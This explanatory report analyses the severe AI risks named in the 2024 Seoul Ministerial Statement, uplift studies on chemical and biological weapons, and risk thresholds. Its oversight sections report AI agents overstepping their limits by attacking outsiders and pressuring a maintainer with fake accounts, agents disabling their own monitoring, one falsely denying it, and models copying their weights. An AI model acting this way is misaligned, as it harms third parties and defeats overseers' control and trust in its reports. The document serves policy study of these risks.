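# The severe AI risks named in the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024

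## What ministers agreed at the AI Seoul Summit

The Seoul Ministerial Statement is a non-binding text on artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued it on 22 May 2024, the last day of the AI Seoul Summit. Much of it concerns innovation, skills and access for developing countries. In the opening section, on safety, the ministers recognised that the most capable AI models could pose "severe risks". They gave two examples: a model might help non-state actors (people or groups not acting for a government) obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight (people's ability to see what an AI system does and to correct or stop it). The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

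The Seoul summit followed a first summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, the participants wanted a follow-up every six months. The Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second meeting as a "mini summit". Leaders met by video on 21 May 2024, and digital ministers met in person in Seoul the next day.

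Both summits dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product a developer builds around it, such as a chatbot. The ministers used the term "frontier AI" without defining it. At Bletchley, governments had also included specialised AI that could cause harm and matched the most advanced models. The definition that companies accepted in Seoul covers only general-purpose AI. It is therefore unclear whether the Ministerial Statement covers specialised tools, such as those for designing proteins.

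### The Seoul documents and their signatories

Governments and companies agreed to four documents at the two-day summit. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reprints the three government documents. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Korea and Singapore) and of the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, a general promise to cooperate on safety, innovation and inclusivity. They annexed to it the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which covers AI safety institutes (the public bodies that test advanced models) and linking them in a network. Neither the Declaration nor the Statement of Intent contains the phrase "severe risks".

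In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks on severe risks before the Paris summit. Only the companies made these promises, which are voluntary.

The fourth document is the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The European signatories are the EU itself, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Ukraine. The United States, Canada, Mexico and Chile signed from the Americas, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from Africa. The signatories from the Middle East are Israel, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and those from Asia and the Pacific are Japan, the Republic of Korea, India, Indonesia, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. Mexico and New Zealand had not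 signed the earlier Bletchley Declaration. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed it but did not sign the Seoul statement, though Ireland belongs to the EU, which did.

Some governments may have signed the statement without attending the ministers' sessions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), lists 19 governments as main participants in those sessions. Nine of the 27 signatories, including Italy, the Netherlands and Mexico, are not on the list, though it may be incomplete because it covers only "main" participants.

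China attended the ministers' meeting but stayed outside the agreements, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), a news report from the closing day. The UK government's press release from the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, also states that China took part in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". Neither account gives a reason for China staying outside the agreements. According to CSIS, the organisers had invited China to the ministers' meeting but not to the leaders' session, and had done the same at Bletchley. One Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, did join the company commitments.

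The statement is not legally binding, and signatories face no penalty for failing to act on it. A note by the Council of the EU (2024) records the European Commission's explanation that all three government texts would be "non-binding instruments". The ministers also use cautious verbs on safety, where they "recognize", "acknowledge", "affirm" and "plan". They call themselves "committed" four times, each time about innovation, education or the spread of the technology. The UK government's press release used stronger wording, saying that the countries were agreeing to develop "shared risk thresholds". In the statement, the ministers only planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, and did not promise that every country would use the same ones.

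### How the statement builds the idea of severe risk

The ministers never defined "severe". They approached it in steps, across three paragraphs of the Ministerial Statement.

Paragraph 1.2 lists criteria that an assessment of frontier AI "may include". They cover a model's capabilities (what it can do when someone makes it try), its limitations, and its propensities (what it tends to do unprompted). They also cover the safeguards already in place and how well these withstand deliberate attack, the model's foreseeable uses and misuses, the larger system it may be built into, and its reach. The list ends with "other relevant risk factors", so it is also open-ended.

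In paragraph 1.3, the ministers narrowed their focus to capabilities that could pose severe risks "in context and without appropriate mitigations". A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering misuse or restricting access. Suppose a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, but its developer has trained it to refuse. Under the ministers' wording, an assessor considers how much harm could follow without the refusals. If that harm could be severe, the risk counts as potentially severe even while the refusals work, and the developer needs adequate mitigations.

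There was good reason to judge risk in this way in 2024. The *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim report by 75 experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that attackers could typically weaken a model's safeguards "with low to moderate effort". An assessment that took those safeguards for granted would have understated the danger. The ministers' wording still allows a model with a potentially severe risk to be sold if its mitigations are appropriate, but they did not explain how anyone should decide that.

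Paragraphs 1.2 and 1.3 are not fully consistent, because 1.2 includes safeguards among the criteria and 1.3 has the assessor set them aside. The natural way to reconcile them is to assess the risk twice, first without safeguards and then with them. Safety engineers commonly do this, but the ministers did not state it explicitly.

The ministers gave the two examples in paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4, introducing both with the words "such severe risks could be posed by". This wording presents them as illustrations and does not exclude other severe risks. In paragraph 1.1, the ministers had already called for guarding against "the full spectrum of AI risks". The weapons example concerns only a model's capability, while the oversight example covers a "capability or propensity".

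The ministers did not set a number of deaths or an amount of damage at which a risk becomes severe. They also did not define how much help a model must give a would-be attacker to "meaningfully assist" one. The interim scientific report by Bengio and others, whose publication the ministers noted, cannot supply these definitions because it uses the heading "severe risks" for a much wider range of risks, including scams, biased decisions, job losses and privacy leaks as well as weapons and loss of control.

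### What the wording leaves out or leaves in doubt

The weapons example covers only help to non-state actors. It does not cover a model that speeds up a government's secret weapons programme, although the ministers affirmed the importance of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bind states. It also omits radiological and nuclear weapons, even though UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which the ministers cited, requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of non-state actors' hands.

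The third risk missing from the statement is cyberattacks carried out with the help of AI. The ministers mentioned attacks on AI models, as a test of safeguards, but not attacks that people use AI to carry out. Because the list of risks is open, the omission does not mean the ministers found such attacks less than severe. A government that wanted thresholds for them could rely on the open wording, but it could not cite a sentence in which the other signatories accepted that they count as severe risks.

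The statement may not cover every frontier model. In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks for the risks of "commercially or publicly available frontier AI models or systems". Read literally, this phrase excludes a model that a company uses only internally, for instance to write software or do research. It may also exclude a model that a government builds for itself. The leaders had used nearly the same phrase the day before in the Seoul Declaration and its annex.

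The limit matters most for the second risk, because a model could deceive its testers or copy itself to another machine before release.

The rest of the paragraph has a broader scope. It refers to outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions" and to a plan for thresholds covering the "design, development, deployment and use" of frontier AI, and neither is limited to models the public can obtain. On this reading, governments planned to identify the point at which an internal model becomes dangerous but did not clearly accept a role in managing it. A more generous reading is possible, since the frameworks also cover the design and development of models that later go on sale, but it would still leave out models that are never sold.

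### Earlier texts with the same two risks

Governments and scientists had already described both risks, in varying words, in four texts from the eight months before May 2024. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published the first, the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, in October 2023. The Bletchley Declaration followed within days. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) at its Beijing meeting. The statement set out red lines, limits that no AI system should cross. The interim scientific report appeared just before the Seoul summit.

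| Text | Weapons | Control | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, October 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; lower barriers, "including for non-state actors" | Models that copy themselves or train other models | Named |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Intentional misuse, with biotechnology as a special concern | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Named |
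| IDAIS, March 2024 | Weapons of mass destruction; help to any actor | Self-copying or self-improvement "without explicit human approval and assistance"; power seeking; deception | Named |
| Bengio, May 2024 | Weapons, with biological weapons as the example | Society can no longer constrain AI systems | Named |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Chemical and biological; help to non-state actors | Circumventing safeguards; manipulation and deception; replication "without explicit human approval or permission" | Not named |

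The Bletchley Declaration had already distinguished deliberate misuse from loss of control, though in general terms. The G7's wording is the closest to the ministers' weapons example, as it also links non-state actors to the development, acquisition and use of weapons. The ministers named only two of the G7's four kinds of weapon, and they mentioned only non-state actors, whom the G7 had included as one group among others.

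The Beijing statement is the nearest match for the ministers' oversight example. Both texts use the words "without explicit human approval" when describing self-copying, and both include deception. The ministers left out power seeking, which was a separate red line in the Beijing statement. The Beijing scientists also wanted no AI system to be able to copy itself without approval, whereas the ministers recognised only that such an ability could pose a severe risk if mitigations were lacking.

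The shared wording does not prove that one text borrowed from another, because researchers who test AI models were already using the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, and the ministers' drafters could have taken it from there. Bengio did sign the Beijing statement and chair the interim report. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, UK government officials were also among the 24 signatories in Beijing, and the United Kingdom then co-hosted the Seoul summit. This shows that the hosts knew the red lines, but not that the drafters drew on them.

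The evidence does not explain the ministers' selection either. In the interim report, Bengio and colleagues found no strong evidence that existing AI could help people make biological weapons, and broad agreement that it could not yet escape society's control. They also found no substantial evidence that it could automate sophisticated cyber operations. As far as anyone could then tell, all three dangers lay mainly in the future, but the ministers named only the first two.

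No earlier draft, negotiating record or participant's account of the drafting appears to be public. There is also no record of why the ministers chose these two examples and left out cyberattack, nuclear weapons and help to states. According to the note by the Council of the EU, the European Commission submitted the three government texts to the Council on 13 May 2024, nine days before the ministers met, and had presented drafts before that. The Commission had to combine two steps of the EU's usual procedure because word that the organisers wanted signatures arrived late.

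## Help with chemical and biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight

No drafting record is public, so readers have to interpret the two examples from the wording and the treaties the ministers cited.

### The weapons clause

Paragraph 1.3 of the AI Seoul Summit statement concerns chemical and biological weapons. The ministers listed four stages (developing such a weapon, producing it, acquiring it and using it) and warned of models that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in "advancing" them. Acquisition covers people who buy or steal a weapon rather than make one. Help with any one of the four stages counts, because the ministers joined them with "or", and the attacker need not complete that stage, because they wrote "advancing".

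The Seoul Ministerial Statement also includes the weapons' "means of delivery" but doesn't define the term. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the statement cites in the next sentence, limits it to missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to deliver such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention uses the broader phrase "weapons, equipment or means of delivery". The broader sense suits the clause better, because a lone attacker is unlikely to build a missile.

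"Meaningfully assist" implies a comparison with what the person could do without the AI system. Researchers call the difference uplift, which is how much more someone can achieve with the system than with other available means, such as a search engine or a library. Suppose 6 of 100 people complete a task with the internet alone, and 9 of 100 similar people complete it with the internet and a chatbot. The uplift is three percentage points, or a factor of 1.5, regardless of how well the chatbot would do in an exam on the subject.

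A model that only repeats textbook facts gives an attacker almost no extra help, so the clause on chemical and biological weapons does not cover it. Current models do more than that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI lets novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches alone. Saving an attacker time could count as meaningful help even if every fact was already public, but the ministers did not say whether it does.

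A model might also help a trained expert more than a novice. Most uplift research is about novices, but the clause is not limited to them, and a professional biologist acting alone is a non-state actor. If a model saved that biologist months of work on a weapon, the clause would apply even if beginners gained nothing. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is still disputed whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make skilled attackers more efficient or enable people with little prior knowledge.

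### What the treaties already require

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its parties from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and from helping anyone else to do so. Parties must destroy any stocks they hold and make the banned acts a crime for people on their territory. The Biological Weapons Convention bars its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and requires them to prohibit and prevent such activity at home.

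Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, including states outside the two conventions. It bars governments from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must also outlaw such attempts and any help or funding for them, and must control related materials.

The ministers supported these texts only "in accordance with each state's obligations". They needed this qualification because the obligations differ. When the ministers met, Israel had signed but not ratified the chemical convention and had not joined the biological one.

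All three texts impose their duties on governments, and none mentions AI. A national law made under Resolution 1540 would apply to a person who knowingly helps a terrorist build a weapon. The resolution does not define what duties a developer has when its model could help a stranger build one, which is the situation the ministers were addressing.

The resolution is more useful for classifying a group that a government secretly backs. It defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A party to the conventions cannot lawfully authorise anyone to make these weapons, so a group it covertly sponsors still counts. If "non-state" simply means not acting for a government, a militia that takes a government's money would count if it chose its own targets, but not if it followed a ministry's orders. The ministers did not adopt either definition. The difference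 hardly matters to a developer testing a model before release, since the model's capability is the same whoever uses it.

### What controlled studies of uplift have found

Quiz scores cannot measure uplift because they test what the model knows without involving the person using it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A beginner may not know what to ask such a model, notice a wrong answer, or have the manual skill to act on a right one. Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled study, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Any difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce is likely to come from the AI.

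In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) distinguished gains in knowledge from "real uplift risk", the risk that AI raises an unskilled person's practical ability enough to make something dangerous. Laboratory studies of this practical ability are rare. Bengio and colleagues point out that a realistic experiment could itself breach the weapons treaties or national security law, so researchers often use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

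As of February 2026, the largest public laboratory trial found that AI gave novices little uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with misuse filters off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

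So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. This partial progress could matter under the ministers' wording, since "advancing" a weapon does not require finishing it.

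AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, and reported that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets those experts attempted. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. These results are compatible with those of the laboratory trial, where participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they lacked manual technique that text conveys poorly.

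Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested whether a model that Amazon had not yet released helped people plan attacks. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They had 527 non-experts draw up attack plans on paper, using either the model or only a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had been made with the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and equaled at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones.

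Only the radiological plans met that test, and the ministers' example did not include radiological weapons. The researchers found no material uplift for biological plans. For chemical plans, the model helped somewhat with revising the operational side but not with the science. Yet the graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biological plans made with its help and 69% of the chemical ones. Expert-level answers alone are therefore poor evidence of uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the criteria when retested.

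In May 2024, the interim report found no strong evidence that AI could help people make biological weapons. There is now good evidence of large gains in knowledge and weak evidence of modest gains in laboratory work, but neither shows that a novice could produce a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their trial did not test whether participants could obtain them. Developers have since replaced the models used in the trial with more capable ones. None of the three studies measured how much AI helps a trained attacker. According to Bengio and colleagues, chemical risks have had less attention than biological ones.

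According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop such weapons.

### The oversight clause

Paragraph 1.4, on a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", includes propensity because the harm may come from the model's own tendencies, whereas in the weapons clause a human attacker supplies the intent. Bengio and colleagues add a third condition for serious loss of control, that people deploy the system where it has the access and opportunity to cause harm.

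The ministers named three ways an AI system could evade human oversight. Safeguard circumvention means getting round or switching off a protective measure, such as a monitor or an access limit. Manipulation and deception target the people overseeing the system. Autonomous replication and adaptation means a system makes or maintains copies or variants of itself, which would make it harder to shut down.

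Models often make false statements by mistake, such as citing a court case that does not exist. Bengio and colleagues use "deception" only for behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others", whether or not the model has a mind. False reports that regularly hide the same kind of action from the people checking the model are deception in this sense. A single false report could be either deception or a mistake.

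The ministers named manipulation only as a way of evading oversight. The clause therefore covers a model that pressures a reviewer into approving its work, but not a chatbot that changes voters' minds about a tax. The ministers did not name political persuasion anywhere in the statement.

The list of ways to evade oversight ends with the words "conducted without explicit human approval or permission", and it is unclear how much of the list they limit. "Conducted" goes most naturally with replication and adaptation, which come just before it, and the limit makes sense there because developers copy and modify models all the time. If the words also limit the other items, a model that bypasses a safeguard on a tester's orders falls outside the clause. If they limit only replication and adaptation, the same test would count as evidence that the model can evade oversight. The ministers also did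 not say whose approval counts, or whether a malicious user could give it.

### Evidence from tests and incidents

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that models showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. In laboratory experiments, models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs". Because of that instruction, the experiments show that models can behave this way but provide little evidence of how inclined they are to do so. Models had also become better at recognising tests, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

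The evidence on replication was thinner. In one experiment, researchers presented a model with what they said were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), and the model copied them to a new server. Models could not yet reliably complete key steps needed to copy themselves in the real world, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power.

In an August 2026 incident report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, said that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations during a test. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, step by step. AISI had asked the agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It ran the test 122 times across several models, and agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of those runs. Of the 19 such actions,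 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and no harm resulted. Conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Even so, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

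In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation to examine whether the model could be excused for taking the outsiders for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 did often reason that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

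The incident fits the oversight clause only partly. The attack on the software project was a cyberattack, and the ministers did not list cyberattacks. The fake accounts fit better because they were meant to manipulate a person acting as a check, but that person, the maintainer, was protecting the project and had no role in supervising the model. The incident is stronger evidence about propensity, because no one had asked Mythos 5 to target outsiders. It still counts even though the safeguards were off, since the ministers planned to judge risks as they would be without mitigations.

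### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents that are closer to what the clause describes but harder to interpret. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair on 3 October disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a different step, and it took that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

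OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and reports that OpenAI had not determined whether they were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

Whether the clause covers these incidents depends first on what "evade" means. If an agent must act in order to escape oversight, the evidence is inconclusive, but if it is enough that people lose track of what the agent is doing, both incidents qualify. The second reading fits the text better, because the ministers named safeguard circumvention without requiring a motive, and a model's motive is very hard to establish.

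The agents had only inferred permission from instructions about something else, but the ministers wrote "explicit" approval. The incidents therefore fall within the clause even if its closing words about approval apply to all three routes.

The false denial is more worrying than the removal of the monitor because it misled the user about the missing safeguard. The denial may have been an error, and one instance is not enough to call it systematic.

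Testing whether an agent can disable monitoring reveals little, because almost any agent with permission to edit a program can delete its monitoring code. It is more useful to measure how often agents do this unasked, and OpenAI is developing tests for that tendency. The Korea Times reports that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. Calculating a rate would also require the number of comparable tasks in which agents left the monitoring alone.

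### How experts rank the two risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The top three risks for severity were "dangerous capabilities", competition between AI developers or states, and "weapons and cyberattacks", in that order. All three had a mean score of 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little.

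The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, both fell to about 12%. Saeri and colleagues caution against reading these personal judgements as real-world frequencies.

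Neither category matches a Seoul clause. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes malware, nuclear weapons and use by states. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception and self-copying, but also weapons development, so it overlaps with both clauses. The experts rated AI misalignment separately, putting its chance of causing a catastrophe at about 17% without further measures and 9% with them. When they chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the highest share for any risk, and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. The study supports the ministers' decision to treat both dangers as severe, but it cannot show which is worse.

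## Thresholds: the point at which a risk counts as severe

Experts may rate both risks as severe, but their ratings do not establish when a particular model becomes too dangerous, and the ministers left that threshold for later work.

### What the ministers promised

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, above which a developer needs further mitigations. In paragraph 1.2 of the AI Seoul Summit statement, the ministers acknowledged their role in identifying thresholds together with companies, civil society, academia and "the international community". Paragraph W3, which does not mention the international community, sets out their plan to work with the other partners to identify the thresholds at which risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations" and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the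 Paris summit.

The ministers did not name anyone to write these proposals or say who would consider them, and no government undertook to adopt the result.

Some accounts published that day went further than the ministers' statement. The UK government's press release mentioned "shared" thresholds, which the ministers had not promised, and described countries as "agreeing when model capabilities could pose 'severe risks'". Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, was more careful in the same release. She said companies would establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work on the point "where risks become severe".

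Under the ministers' wording, a developer may still release a model with a severe risk if its mitigations are appropriate, whereas a red line rules the model out. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* blurred this difference by saying in its headline that 27 nations and the EU would "set red lines on AI risk" and replacing "severe" with "unacceptable" in the text below. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also blurred it by stating that governments and companies had both stressed thresholds above which risk would be unacceptable, when only the companies had.

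### Four kinds of threshold

People use the word "threshold" for at least four different things, which causes part of the confusion. The definitions below follow *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025).

| Kind | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | In US aviation, at most one failure that prevents safe flight and landing per billion flight hours |
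| Capability threshold | What a model can do, usually paired with the mitigations this calls for | A model that helps with a biological weapon much more than the internet does needs stronger misuse filters |
| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations | No AI system may be able to copy itself without human approval |
| Training-compute threshold | The number of calculations used to train a model | Under the EU's AI Act, 10²⁵ operations bring extra duties |

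Training compute is easier to measure than capabilities or risk, but it is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer study. Capabilities are a better guide. People ultimately care about risk, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate.

Usage varies. OpenAI has called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, once used that term for all kinds of threshold. Some people use "capability threshold" for the capability alone and treat the mitigations as a response to it.

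The plan in paragraph W3 covers two of the four kinds of threshold. Identifying when "the level of risk" is severe means setting a risk threshold, and defining dangerous capabilities is the first half of setting a capability threshold. The ministers did not mention training compute or red lines.

### The test that companies accepted

The day before the ministers met, 16 companies accepted a different test in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. It may base them on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or how people will use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. According to the UK government, the companies also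 promised not to build or release a model if no safeguards can bring its risk under the threshold. The UK and Republic of Korea governments had added more organisations to the list by 7 February 2025.

Both tests are based on what could happen without adequate mitigation. The ministers wanted to identify when a risk becomes severe, while the companies wanted to identify when a severe risk becomes intolerable. The companies also said what they would do if a risk reached that point, which the ministers did not.

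### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack of a given size, each with a 0.1% chance of success. That gives 0.01 expected successful attacks a year, or one a century. If a new model raises each group's chance to 0.5%, the expected number rises to 0.05 a year. The model adds 0.04 a year, or one extra successful attack every 25 years.

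Suppose the limit on added risk is 0.01 attacks a year. Without safeguards, the model adds 0.04, four times the limit, so by the ministers' test the risk is severe and the developer needs mitigations. Safeguards that remove 80% of the uplift reduce the added risk to 0.008. A company that used the same limit for its own test could then release the model.

The same arithmetic can produce a capability threshold. With ten groups, the added risk reaches 0.01 when the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, so evaluators would look for signs of that much uplift. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting capability thresholds this way, by choosing a risk limit, tracing the paths from a model's abilities to the harm, and working back to the ability that would exceed the limit.

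Small errors can reverse the result. If the safeguards remove 70% of the uplift instead of 80%, the added risk is 0.012 and the model fails. If there are 13 groups instead of 10, the added risk is 0.0104 and the model also fails.

Nobody can measure these inputs well:

- **The number of groups.** Attackers hide, and the model might tempt people who would otherwise not have tried. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold the intelligence on attackers while companies know what their models can do, so neither has the whole picture.
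- **The chance of success without the model.** There have been too few attacks of this kind to give a reliable rate.
- **The uplift.** The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling of success, and on harmless tasks.
- **The effect of safeguards.** Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, judged that users could get round or undo virtually all safeguards of the time. A developer that publishes a model's weights also cannot take them back.

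Whether a model passes also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose each developer measures added risk against the models already on sale, and five models in turn each add 0.008. Each model passes, but together they add 0.04, the amount that ruled out the first model without safeguards. Raman and colleagues call such comparisons a "slippery slope" and object to them most strongly for models with published weights.

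### The case for thresholds and the objections

Koessler and colleagues favour thresholds partly because a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder. If the limit is in common units, such as expected deaths, a company can also apply the same standard to biological and cyber risks. A regulator that sets only the limit leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

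The argument works only if people can estimate the risk, agree on a limit, detect a breach and then act on it, and each of these premises can be disputed.

Aviation has a working risk threshold of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one about every 20 years on average, and regulators can check such a figure against a long record of flights. The risk from frontier AI is harder to estimate because there is little incident data, its uses are too varied to list, and the models keep changing. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a panel where some participants answered the complaint that AI is too new by saying that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair answer, but a model's safeguards, unlike a reactor, face an intelligent adversary looking for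 weak points.

Koessler and colleagues accept that current risk estimates are unreliable. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. This is sensible, but it loses some of the constraint that made a fixed limit attractive, since a company can always find another consideration that outweighs the estimate.

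Raman and colleagues respond more cautiously to the same uncertainty. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, which developers would reach while a risk is "substantial" but not yet severe. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they propose a threshold at which a model is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. For deception, the threshold is the ability to "substantially and persistently" deceive evaluators about the model's abilities or safety. These proposals are more specific than anything in the Seoul statement, but they define "substantial" only as more than detectable, so two evaluators could still disagree about the same model.

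**Agreeing on a limit.** Experts at a November 2024 meeting noted that how much risk a model poses is a factual question, but how much to accept is a matter of values (OECD, 2024). Countries differ widely even over familiar dangers. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For transporting dangerous substances, a British regulator treated a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. A Swiss regulator's limits for fixed installations and tunnels were 100,000 times stricter. These limits cover different activities, but both countries signed the Seoul statement, and its signatories would have to resolve differences of this kind to share a numerical threshold.

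Governments could begin without numbers. Before the Paris summit, *AI risk thresholds*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed interim thresholds that would combine a limit on training compute with warning signs such as a model's ability to help synthesise biological agents or to copy itself. Experts would quantify these where possible. Regulators in radiology and food safety have also used expert consensus where data were scarce. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies make the value judgement whenever they release a model, so refusing to choose a limit does not avoid it.

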